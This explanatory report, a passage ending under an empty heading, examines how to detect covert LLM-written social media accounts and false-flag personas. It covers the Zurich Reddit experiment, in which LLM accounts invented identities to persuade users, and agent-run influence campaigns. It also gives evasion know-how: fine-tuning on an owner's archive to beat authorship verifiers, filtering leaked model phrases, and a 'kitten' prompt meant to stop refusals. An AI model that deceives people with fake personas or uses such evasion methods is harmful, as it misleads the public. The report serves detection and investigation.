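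Subject matter could also mislead the investigator in the other direction, because Ruth's real tax posts might fail for not being about slugs. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested six forensic methods. For three of them, they reduced the influence of subject matter by replacing nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels before comparing texts, leaving small words and punctuation. "The slugs ate my lettuce" and "the council raised my bill" both become "the [noun] [verb] my [noun]", so what remains depends more on the writer's habits than on the topic.

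In one study, GPT-4o rewrote other people's emails, text messages and tweets in the style of a target author. The detection methods mostly rejected these imitations as not the target's writing, and more elaborate instructions to the LLM didn't reliably help the imitations pass. The methods were most confident in rejecting tweets and least confident in rejecting emails. The tweets came from people who had posted heavily in 2014.

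Oddly, two of the methods, LUAR and a similar model called STAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than texts by other real people. The imitations used a more varied vocabulary than the people they copied, who tended to repeat themselves. Zeng and Nini suspect that these methods may partly be detecting AI text by accident. If so, verification and detection are less independent than they seem, and removing signs of AI from a text might weaken both.

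More determined attacks have done better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which LLM attacks on modern verification systems succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) says that such attacks weaken stylistic evidence, but it also cites a study in which GPT-4o's imitations of an author remained statistically distinguishable from the author's real work.

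### What the old posts are worth

A post can pass as human without passing as Ruth's. Her neighbour Tomasz writes like a human, but a working verifier should still reject his posts as hers. It should also reject posts that someone who buys her account writes by hand, which no AI-text detector could catch. The same ought to apply to a model fine-tuned on strangers' tweets, since it has learned how people write on X but nothing about Ruth. This last point is an inference, because Dawkins and colleagues didn't compare their posts with any individual's writing.

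The archive makes the second test possible, and its size helps. In Sawant's check on real blog posts, LUAR scored 0.76 at telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With five posts on each side, it scored 0.96. An investigator can also use Ruth's posts from before ChatGPT to measure how much her style normally varied. If her 2019 complaints about parking differ from her gardening posts as much as the tax posts do, the tax posts' mismatch means very little.

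A failed verification also doesn't show that somebody else has taken over the account. The editing experiment by Baumler and colleagues suggests that Ruth could fail the comparison if she posted LLM drafts, even ones she had planned, argued over and edited herself.

### Training on the whole archive

The obvious way to beat the comparison is to fine-tune a model on everything Ruth has posted. Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study partly because ordinary users supply too few samples. That is a sensible assumption for someone using a writing assistant, but not for an established account. At three posts a week since 2018, Ruth would have about 1,200 posts, which is between the 800 and 2,000 tweets that Dawkins and colleagues used. Anyone who buys or steals the account gets all of them, and a stranger could copy most from her public page.

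Sawant thinks that closing the gap between imitations and real authors will probably take this kind of training. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier work in which training a model on one author's texts was effective for imitating that author's style. Neither they nor Sawant, Wang and colleagues, or Zeng and Nini tested a fine-tuned model against a verifier, so their reassuring results apply to an operator who doesn't fine-tune. I expect fine-tuning to make detection less accurate, but it is hard to say by how much, because going from generic tweets to one person's habits is a bigger step than going from chatbot prose to generic tweets.

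Nobody seems to have tested authorship verification on real long-lived accounts that switched to an LLM at a known date. The imitation studies used real people's writing, but the researchers produced the imitations. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* followed real commenters across ChatGPT's release. A detector rated the less active ones as significantly less human afterwards and the most active ones as very slightly more human. That study didn't compare each person's later comments with their earlier ones to verify the author, and it couldn't establish which commenters had used an LLM.

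Desai and colleagues also used real accounts. When Claude Fable 5.2 named an author with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. That result is for genuine writing, and an LLM that recognises an account owner's writing from memory might also attribute a good forgery to that owner.

The missing experiment looks affordable. Researchers could ask a few hundred people who have posted since before 2022 for permission to train a model on each person's archive. They could then mix the model's posts with new ones that the volunteers write unaided, and measure how often a verifier picks out the real author. Until someone does this, a match between Ruth's new posts and her old ones is weaker evidence that she wrote the new ones than the published rejection rates suggest.

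## How have covert LLM accounts been caught in practice?

In the best-documented cases, covert LLM accounts were exposed because their operators made mistakes, because many accounts behaved alike, or because a platform or an AI company had private records of them. In one case the operators admitted what they had done. Most operators had created or bought their accounts for the purpose. None of the cases below involves an established account whose real owner, acting alone, began posting LLM-written advocacy, as Ruth may have done.

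### The University of Zurich experiment

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had LLM accounts argue there without telling anyone. They summarised the results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an abstract without named authors.

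Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* describes the 34 accounts used in the experiment as created to post AI-generated content, so they had no long history for readers to trust or investigators to check.

Software selected posts that an LLM could answer without knowing about events after 2023, then assigned each one at random to one of three methods:

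- Generic: the LLMs saw only the post.
- Personalised: another LLM first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- Community aligned: a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and had an LLM pick the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

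| Who wrote the comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised LLM | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic LLM | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned LLM | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Guessing the poster's age and politics had almost no effect on how often the models earned deltas. The fine-tuned model earned them about half as often as the others. Fine-tuning on real posts is also an effective way to evade detectors, so an operator who uses it may lose some persuasiveness.

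The comparison with human users probably favors the LLMs. Each LLM comment was chosen as the best of 16 candidates, while the human figure covers every direct reply, including careless ones. The researchers also discarded any post that someone later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061 posts. A delta records what a poster conceded in public that day, and the change of view may not last.

### How the experiment came to light

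According to the abstract, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet, because the forum bars people from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith. The comments had a median length of 226 words, and in Jabarian and Imas's tests the best commercial detectors made few mistakes on texts of about that length. Running one of these detectors on the forum might well have exposed the generic and personalised comments, but the published reports don't mention such a check.

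Reddit's filters caught some of the accounts. When the moderators went public, they named 13 accounts and said that Reddit had already removed others, which suggests that the filters caught about 21 of the 34. Reddit hasn't explained what triggered the removals. Its spam filters may have reacted to new accounts behaving oddly, without detecting any AI text.

The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit suspended the remaining accounts, and the university gave the project's leader a formal warning but declined to block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish.

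### Reconciling the numbers

Published counts of the experiment's comments disagree:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,783 comments | The total in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* |
| 1,532 comments | The archive that Reddit let the moderators release, with 33 of the 34 accounts |
| 1,061 posts | Posts that received a comment, according to the abstract |
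| 478 posts | Posts left after the researchers dropped deleted ones |

The missing account explains only part of the gap between the first two totals. The other 33 accounts averaged 46 comments each, so one more would add about a fifth of the 251 missing comments. Deletions probably explain much of the rest. The abstract's figure is lower than the archive's partly because the researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running. The archive also covers five Reddit forums, not just r/ChangeMyView, so the researchers may have posted some comments to make the accounts look normal.

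The Decoder also gives a total of 137 deltas, which is too few to cover all 34 accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) cites public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account, so 34 accounts would have earned at least 204. The 137 deltas do fit the 13 accounts the moderators named, at about ten or eleven each. Dividing 137 by 1,783 to get a success rate of 8% would therefore probably be misleading.

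### Invented lives

The accounts supported their arguments with made-up biographies. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another argued against banning paid surrogacy by claiming it had worked as a surrogate mother. Others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans.

Jaidka and Ahmed had an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, label all 1,532 archived comments. In 42.9%, the commenter claimed a social, professional or experiential identity. In 64.7%, the argument rested partly on first-person experience, which is always invented when an LLM writes it, while only 3.9% claimed formal credentials. Three-quarters cited outside authority such as laws or research.

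Jaidka and Ahmed call this pattern the agents' apparent signature, because earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority. But those studies used other comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed have not yet compared the LLM comments with human ones in the same threads. They also found that 93.3% of the LLM comments disagreed with or corrected the poster. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, so honest direct replies should usually do the same.

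The labelling treated each comment separately, so it can't show whether any account contradicted itself. Checking for contradictions would be a natural test, since an account that claims to be a surrogate mother in January and a male veteran in March is suspect. It is also one of the few tests that work better on older accounts. Ruth has mentioned her garden, her council and presumably her family for eight years, and a stranger writing in her name could easily get a detail wrong. An LLM given her whole archive would make fewer such mistakes.

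### Clemson's "digital yard signs"

Researchers can sometimes expose a network using only public posts. During the 2024 US election, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University identified at least 686 accounts on X that had made more than 130,000 posts (*Digital Yard Signs*, 2024). The accounts posed as conservatives, supported Donald Trump, and attacked Democratic Senate candidates. They also backed a candidate in each of two Republican primaries, but both candidates lost.

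The accounts were new. The first post dates from January 2024, and most accounts started posting soon after they were created. They averaged 24 followers, most of whom seemed to be fake.

The network lacked an audience, so it posted only replies. A reply to a senator appears under the senator's post, where people can see it without following the account that wrote it. A typical reply got several dozen views, so the network's replies probably got millions in total. They drew only about one like or repost for every 23 posts. The accounts never answered anyone who replied to them. They also posted a lot about football, hockey, basketball and baseball, which Linvill and Warren think was camouflage.

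Parts of the LLM's instructions appeared in the posts and exposed the network. In May 2024 one account told a senator that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". The next month the operator switched to Dolphin, a freely available model with fewer restrictions, and the leaks got worse. Dolphin added notes confirming that a post met the user's request or avoided mentioning Israel as instructed. Some posts mentioned saving kittens, a reference to the standard instructions published by Dolphin's creator, which tell the model that a kitten dies whenever it refuses a request.

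This evidence is unusually good because it shows that an LLM wrote the posts on someone's instructions, and what some of those instructions were. However, Linvill and Warren don't explain how they got from the leaking accounts to the full list of 686, so it is hard to judge how many genuine accounts the list might include. They also couldn't identify the operator, though they thought a domestic campaign was possible and a lone enthusiast or a foreign state unlikely.

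An operator can prevent such leaks by blocking any post that contains phrases like "language model" or "user's request". The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it, and nobody reported a leak.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation published in September, described mostly automated operations. Operators linked to Iran, China and Israeli firms downloaded Chinese open models and used them to run agents, programs that can operate other software on their own. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and used them to post about politics.

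According to the text reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. None of them has published the evidence, and most of the claims come from unnamed officials, who considered the campaigns crude.

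The Iranian campaign is the best documented publicly, because Meta seems to have removed the same accounts in August. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports four accounts on Facebook and 31 on Instagram. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta removes Iran-linked network that faked American personas* (2026) reports that they posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The Times reports nearly 80,000 followers for the Iranian campaign it covers and describes the same tactics, such as tagging journalists and politicians. If these are the same accounts, the campaign that worried officials most had 35 accounts, at least on Meta's platforms.

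The Instagram accounts had at least 2,500 followers on average, about 100 times as many as the Clemson accounts. Some of those followers may have been fake. Nobody has reported how old the accounts were.

### Bought accounts

One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, is the only operator in these cases known to have bought accounts. US officials told the Times that IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts, some supporting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposing him. The firm disputes this. In The Jerusalem Post's summary of the *NYT* investigation (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek says IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. He describes the project as defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models, and says the agents' comments didn't boost engagement much.

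Both stories could be partly true. A firm can do research on live platforms, as the Zurich team did, and still deceive the people who read its posts.

Nine in ten of the purchased accounts were useless, though Sellek doesn't say why. They were probably also cheap, since 10,000 accounts at the median price of $157 that Stivala found on account marketplaces would have cost about $1.6 million, a lot for an experiment. IntelEye more likely bought bulk accounts with few followers than accounts like Ruth's.

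### How common are agent-run accounts?

Agents don't seem to have taken over influence operations yet. *More sophistication, less slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, tracks inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X. From 2024 to 2026, the number of these accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and their post volume fell by half. The analysts think the operators are using AI to write better posts, not more of them. But the analysts can count only the accounts they recognise, so they would miss an agent that passes for a person.

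Nearly all the operations that get caught now use AI in some way. Every covert network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI, even if only for profile pictures. One Russian network had AI-generated photos and videos of the same invented people, along with biographies and research articles to back them up. Many honest users also post with AI, so its presence does little to distinguish covert accounts from honest ones, and investigators mostly rely on other signals.

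### Who can see which signals

| Signal | Outside researchers | The platform | The AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting times | Yes | Yes | Only the times of prompts |
| Reply targets | Yes | Yes | If the operator pastes them in |
| Accounts acting together | Partly | Yes | If one customer writes for them all |
| Shared devices or internet addresses | Rarely | Yes | For its own customers |
| Country of connection | On X, as a label | Yes | For its own customers |
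| Change of name | With saved copies of the profile | Yes | No |
| Change of subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts and drafts | Only if they leak into posts | Only if they leak into posts | Yes, if the operator uses its model |

Posting times can reveal someone's working day. The hours from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Tehran are 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. in San Diego during the summer, so a "San Diego student" who posts mostly in those hours looks suspicious. But students stay up late, and scheduling software easily removes the pattern. The Zurich team similarly used a random delay so that replies wouldn't arrive seconds after a post.

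Natural reply patterns are harder to fake because they take effort. The Clemson accounts only replied and never continued a conversation. The Zurich archive looks similar, with 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never commented twice in the same thread. That is odd on a debate forum, and anyone could have seen it in the accounts' profiles. However, the archive may omit some follow-up comments, and a current LLM agent could easily be prompted to argue back.

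Platforms rely on coordination more than any other signal. Meta's rules prohibit coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which it defines as networks of accounts working together to mislead people using false identities. Meta enforces the rule based on how the accounts behave, not what they post. The definition needs both parts because real campaigners also coordinate. For example, two hundred members of a gardening club might all post the same complaint about slug pellets on the same evening without lying about who they are.

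Outsiders can look for identical phrases, accounts created in the same week, or groups that always reply to the same people. Platforms can also check whether accounts share a device, phone number or IP address. For example, The Record reports that Meta removed about 300 Iranian-linked accounts and pages after finding coordinated behaviour and links to earlier Iranian operations. The network began on X in 2024 and reached Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Its operators tried to build relationships before introducing political messages, but Meta found them within months of their arrival on its platforms.

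Shared suppliers can link campaigns that have little else in common. Meta connected a Russian state-linked organisation, ANO Dialog, to a long-running operation called Doppelganger partly because both had outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar techniques to redirect people between web addresses. Outsiders can sometimes trace web addresses, and Meta publishes technical details of the networks it removes so that others can search for them, but contractor records are much harder to get.

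### X's country labels

In November 2025, X added a panel to profiles showing when an account joined, how often it has changed its username, and the country or region where it is based, which only platforms used to know. Within days, users found that several popular accounts posting as American Trump supporters were labeled as based in places such as Eastern Europe and Nigeria.

The labels also caused false accusations. A user who travels, connects through a virtual private network (VPN, which hides the real location) or has a phone contract from another country can get a misleading label. X acknowledged errors and withdrew one field, the country where an account was created, because it was unreliable for some older accounts. This method would be most useful for older accounts, since they may have changed hands.

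Even a correct label shows only where someone connects from. An American living in Lagos may sincerely support Trump, and a foreign operator can rent a connection in Ohio. If Ruth's label changed from her own country to another in the same week as her first tax post, that would be worth investigating. But X displays only the current label, so someone would need to have saved the old one. The label also wouldn't change if a lobby group in Ruth's own country were behind her posts.

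### Signs of a sale or a hijacking

When an account changes hands, the new operator usually has to log in from a new device and change the password, email address and phone number. The platform records these changes, but outsiders can't see them. Each one can have an innocent explanation, such as a new phone, but few people make them all within a few hours.

People outside the platform depend on the profile. Many platforms give each account a permanent number that stays the same when the account is renamed, so a researcher with saved copies of old profiles can see that a cooking account has become a political one. If a buyer keeps the old name and photograph, the only public signs are a change in subject and perhaps in style.

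Investigators have an advantage with hijacked accounts because the victim usually complains. The victim can contact the platform, tell neighbours or post from another account, whereas someone who sold their account has good reason to keep quiet.

Accounts created and left to age are a separate problem. Meta notes in its chapter on scams that dormant accounts give detectors no content to classify. Its investigators found such operations through coordination, structural oddities and tips from partners. They also found that scammers increasingly specialise, with one group creating accounts and another using them, and that each handover gives the platform a chance to detect the operation. The same should apply when political accounts are sold, but only if ownership really changes.

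### AI companies' usage logs

An AI company can see a campaign's drafts. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying it may see an operation on Claude "while the operation is still being built", before the posts reach any platform.

Operators of covert accounts have revealed information to chatbots that social media platforms might not see. In OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), a group of ChatGPT users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese but asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. A platform would have seen only the American voices. In OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), a similar group connected through VPNs, which might have concealed their location from a platform, but also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. In GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), Ben Nimmo of OpenAI describes an operation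 that used ChatGPT to write what looked like its own marketing materials. These advertised "fake social media campaigns", which matched what the operation was doing online.

An LLM provider's logs can reveal coordination that a social media platform would miss. If one customer asks for a complaint about taxes in the voice of a nurse, then a farmer, then a student, the deception is clear even if three real people later post the complaints from three different homes.

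An AI company's logs don't show what happened to the text after a model wrote it. The company has to search for the text online to find out whether anyone posted it, where, and to what effect. Operators also use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators, so OpenAI had evidence of only part of the work.

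Open models remove this evidence because no company logs their use on private hardware. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that no company can shut them down there. The Clemson operator switched to open models in 2024, and the agent-run campaigns of 2026 used Chinese models from the start.

### One real account acting alone

Coordination signals depend on comparing accounts, and the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of accounts. With n accounts, investigators can compare

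n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs

The 686 Clemson accounts form 234,955 pairs, any of which might share a phrase, a creation date or a habit. The 35 Iranian accounts on Meta's platforms form 595 pairs, two accounts form one, and a single account forms none.

Suppose Ruth is real, still lives in the same town, and now posts LLM-written arguments that a lobby group emails to her. Her account dates from 2018 and wasn't created in the same week as hundreds of others. Her followers are real, and she answers their replies. She logs in on her own phone, so there is no new device or unfamiliar country. Her username hasn't changed. Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour might not cover her either, because she isn't using a false identity.

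Only two of the signals in the table might change. The first is her subject, which did change, but anyone with a large new tax bill would change subject too. The second is leftover chatbot text. If she was careless, she might paste in the chatbot's opening line along with the argument. Readers would then know that an LLM wrote the post, but not that somebody was paying her.

The AI company's logs might not help either. If Ruth wrote the posts with ChatGPT, her history would contain requests for help with an argument about property tax, much like those of many other customers. If the lobby group wrote them, the evidence would be in its own account among its ordinary press releases, and the AI company would have to connect that text with a gardener's profile on another platform.

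If a lobby group recruited 200 real people like Ruth, investigators would have 19,900 pairs of accounts to compare and might notice the same arguments appearing in the same order. The group could avoid that by having an LLM write each person's posts separately, in that person's style. The recruits would still have their own devices, homes and followers. The payments would connect them, but platforms don't normally see payments made outside their own systems, so the evidence would probably have to come from a bank, an employee of the group, or one of the 200.

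## Can a false-flag persona be told from a sincere one?

A false-flag persona can sometimes be told from a sincere one, but rarely from its posts alone. Such a persona pretends to belong to a group or side to steer it, discredit it or borrow its credibility. Investigators have mostly exposed these personas through platform records and the operators' paperwork, or by contacting the people and organisations the personas named. Writing style and AI-text scores do little to distinguish an invented person from a real one who uses ChatGPT.

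### Forms of false flag

An operator can pose as a member of a group to argue against the group's usual view. A call to cut the town council's budget sounds more convincing from someone who claims to work for the council. One account in the Zurich experiment claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

An operator can also pose as an extreme member of a group to make outsiders think worse of the group. A recent example appears to be "John Doomer", an X account that warned of an imminent AI apocalypse. One post showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", and others boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' cooling systems. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the industry watchdog Tyler Johnston connected the account to Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for the AI industry.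 They also connected the nonprofit to "Doomers are dumb", an account on the opposite side.

Other operators invent a research institute or a journalist to seem authoritative. These personas don't need years of past posts because readers trust the institute's academic appearance or the news outlet that printed the article.

### Jenna Abrams

The best-known long-lived false persona, "Jenna Abrams", predates LLMs. She posed as an outspoken American conservative and had nearly 70,000 Twitter followers. Employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian government-funded "troll farm" in St Petersburg, ran the account from about 2014 to 2017. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2017), news outlets including USA Today, the Washington Post and the BBC featured her, and many repeated her false claim that CNN had aired pornography during a food programme. A Daily Beast investigation found that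 she also advocated a return to segregation.

Checking whether Jenna existed elsewhere online would not have exposed her, because the persona was also active on WordPress, Medium, Telegram and Gab (Bruns 2018, *The Microcelebrity Performance Strategies of a Russian Troll Account*). The proof came from Congress, whose investigators had worked with social media companies. House Democrats published a list of more than 2,750 of the agency's accounts, including hers.

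Checking for a change of author would have settled little. It might have found several authors if employees took turns writing, but politicians' accounts often have several authors too, because staff help write them.

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, the Clemson researchers who later found the "digital yard signs" network, studied the agency's accounts with colleagues. Axios' *Study clarifies goals of Russia's 2016 social media campaign* (2018) reports that 52.6% of the tweets in a random sample from the month before the 2016 election were "camouflage", which made an account look normal. Another 19% promoted a right-wing worldview and 12.8% a left-wing one, even though the agency had most reason to talk about politics that month. Ruth's eight years of posts about slugs are therefore weaker evidence that she is real than her followers probably assume.

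Some of the agency's accounts may once have belonged to other people, since the tweets Warren and Linvill analysed in *Troll Factories* go back to September 2009, about four years before the agency started work. The accounts fell into five types, including "right troll", "left troll" and "hashtag gamer", and accounts of the same type behaved consistently. That pattern is easy to see with a list of the agency's accounts, but a reader following one of them would have had nothing to compare it with.

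The agency's methods also differed from the popular image of trolling. In a later article, Warren and Linvill write that professional trolls don't go online to antagonise the other side. An operator who wants to steer a group needs its members to like them. But John Doomer's abusive posts would suit an operator who wants to embarrass a group, so hostility can't be a general test for false flags.

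### Fronts and false journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank with a fictitious leader, "Mia Clark". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the group mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released fake audio of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government denied. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that the operators impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

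According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Some of these reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the centre.

The centre's Latin American staff, who wrote most of its content, apparently didn't know they were working for a Russian group. A reporter who visited would have met real people, perhaps with sincere opinions, who honestly denied knowing of any link to Russia. Ruth could be in the same position if a local "taxpayers' association" she writes for were a front.

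The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI thought the activity resembled a commercial influence-for-hire campaign but didn't attribute it to a particular group.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-level impact scale, where most campaigns get 1 or 2. It also found that planting stories in established media seemed to reach more people than running fake social media accounts. The ratings mostly measure how far a story spread, using signs such as fact-checks and official denials, not how many people believed it. The Iranian articles often got few comments.

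The International Burke Institute, the Russian-promoted front that OpenAI exposed in August, claimed on its website that its experts included real scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site also listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. An author told Fortune (2026) that she hadn't known the site was using her name. Two other listed scholars, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed. The institute also listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

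Asking these people and organisations took little effort and needed no AI detector. The language clue was weak. OpenAI noticed that the site called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light, which suggests machine translation from a Slavic language. But Israel, where the institute claimed to be based, has more than a million Russian speakers, so a genuine Israeli institute could easily have made the same mistake.

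OpenAI's other evidence was stronger. The people promoting the institute prompted ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Some real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but even with access to the prompts, OpenAI couldn't determine whether they were accomplices, employees or dupes of the operators.

### Five explanations for one account

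Suppose Ruth's daily tax arguments have one of five explanations:

- She is sincere and uses an LLM to write them.
- She is sincere, has changed her mind about taxes, and writes them herself.
- She is real, and a campaign group pays her to post.
- Somebody else has taken over her account.
- Ruth never existed, and the campaign invented her years ago.

Evidence helps distinguish between explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. The table gives rough guesses at how often an investigator with full access to the relevant records would find each piece of evidence. The exact figures are invented, and the differences within each row matter most.

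| Evidence | Uses an LLM | Changed her mind | Paid | Hijacked | False flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector labels most tax posts AI | 90% | 5% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Style changes sharply with the first tax post | 80% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| The account denies any deception | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Details of her life contradict each other | 10% | 3% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Logins always came from another country | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 60% |
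| Logins moved to a new device and country that week | 1% | 1% | 1% | 80% | 5% |
| The campaign paid whoever runs the account | 1% | 1% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Somebody had instructions to post as Ruth and as other locals | 1% | 1% | 5% | 50% | 80% |

The detector result counts strongly against an unaided writer, but it hardly separates an honest LLM user from a paid, hijacked or invented account. To combine the first two rows, an investigator can multiply the figures in each column, treating the rows as independent, then divide each product by the sum of all five. For the false flag, that is

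(0.8 × 0.6) ÷ 2.43 = 20%

If all five explanations start out equally likely, a false flag has a 20% probability. The detector result and the style change together leave it at 20% and raise honest LLM use to 30%. Treating the two signals as independent overstates the evidence, because the same LLM habits can trigger both.

The platform's login records can be much stronger evidence. If the logins had always come from another country, the probability of a false flag would rise from 20% to 90%. The table gives a false-flag account only a 60% chance of showing this pattern because its operator could hide their location with a VPN.

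Contradictory details of Ruth's life, together with the first two rows, would raise the combined probability of hijacking and false flag to 80%, but would not show which it is. An honest owner might also cause them by posting an LLM's invented anecdote without reading it. If Ruth is known to have two children, "As a mother of three" is therefore weaker evidence against her than a mistake about something a real owner would check, such as the name of her own street.

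A denial is not evidence that a persona is sincere, because almost everyone accused issues one. Zelitch reports that after Twitter banned Jenna Abrams, a blog post in her name dismissed the claim that she was a Russian agent. The Burke Institute also published a heated, unsigned rebuttal.

People whom a campaign approaches can provide evidence of payment. Lorenz learned about one campaign because its organisers tried to recruit her. Marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to promote its message about the threat from Chinese AI. In another case, CJR's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026) reports that about thirty FBI agents searched the home of Lauren Chen, a right-wing influencer who ran an allegedly Russian-backed media company, and seized her electronics. A paid influencer may still be sincere, since a campaign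 would naturally look for people who already agree with it.

### "He's a plant"

The hardest claim to check is that an embarrassing ally is secretly working for the other side. Suppose Colin, who supports a campaign for a tax cap, posts a photograph of a councillor's house with a threat underneath. The local newspaper reports it, and the campaign announces that Colin is a plant.

The campaign can accuse Colin of being a plant without any evidence. A threat from him would help an opponent, which fits the accusation, but it fits a genuine hothead equally well. If the campaign has 20,000 supporters online and one in 1,000 makes threats, 20 of them are genuine hotheads. If opponents also run two false accounts that make threats, a threatening account has a 2 in 22 chance of being a plant, or about 9%.

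Colin will struggle to refute the accusation. A plant would also deny it, so his denial proves little. If he shows his passport, the campaign can say that somebody paid him, and if he publishes his bank statements, it can say that he was paid in cash. Each reply introduces a new explanation that needs different evidence, so the accuser should have to choose one and stick to it.

The false-flag accusation also helps the campaign whether or not it is true, because the campaign avoids condemning a supporter and its opponents look dishonest. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but the accusation may still be true. The Internet Research Agency, for example, ran accounts on both sides. In The Journalist's Resource, Linvill says the agency tried to push both sides to extremes while also favouring Donald Trump.

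The John Doomer case is stronger than Colin's because outside reporters, rather than an embarrassed ally, made the connection. But Obsolete doesn't explain the basis for the connection, and a link to a contractor wouldn't show that Build American AI ordered or even saw the posts. When Johnston caught the nonprofit paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics, its sister organisation, Leading the Future, said that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* makes the accusation more strongly, as its title shows. The rifle post is menacing, but "we don't call 911" is a common slogan among American gun owners and doesn't tell anyone to attack.

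### What would count as proof

To prove a false flag, investigators must show both that whoever runs the account isn't the person it describes and that they are working for a side or purpose it hides. The best evidence for the first is the platform's login and ownership records, or confirmation from a supposed employer that the person never worked there. For the second, investigators need instructions, work reports or payments that connect the account to a sponsor. A confession can cover both if the person confessing can prove they control the account, for example by posting an agreed phrase from it.

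The Social Research Center comes closest to meeting this standard, because its operators wrote down how they managed it. OpenAI still holds most of the evidence, so outsiders have to trust the company's interpretation. Confirmation from a second company helps, but less if both relied on the same material. Meta acted against the Burke Institute's network after reviewing information that OpenAI had shared.

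Proving that Ruth is sincere is harder still. Neighbours who have known her for years could confirm that she exists, and she could show them that she controls the account. That would rule out an invented persona and a hijacking, but the neighbours could not confirm that she is unpaid.

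## What does a positive detection prove about one account?

A positive detection can be strong evidence that an LLM helped write an account's posts, but it is weak evidence that the account is deceiving anyone. Many honest people now post text that an LLM wrote or reworked, and a detector flags their accounts along with the covert ones. How much a flag proves about one account depends on how often the detector flags covert accounts, how often it flags honest ones, and how common covert accounts are.

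### Bayes' rule

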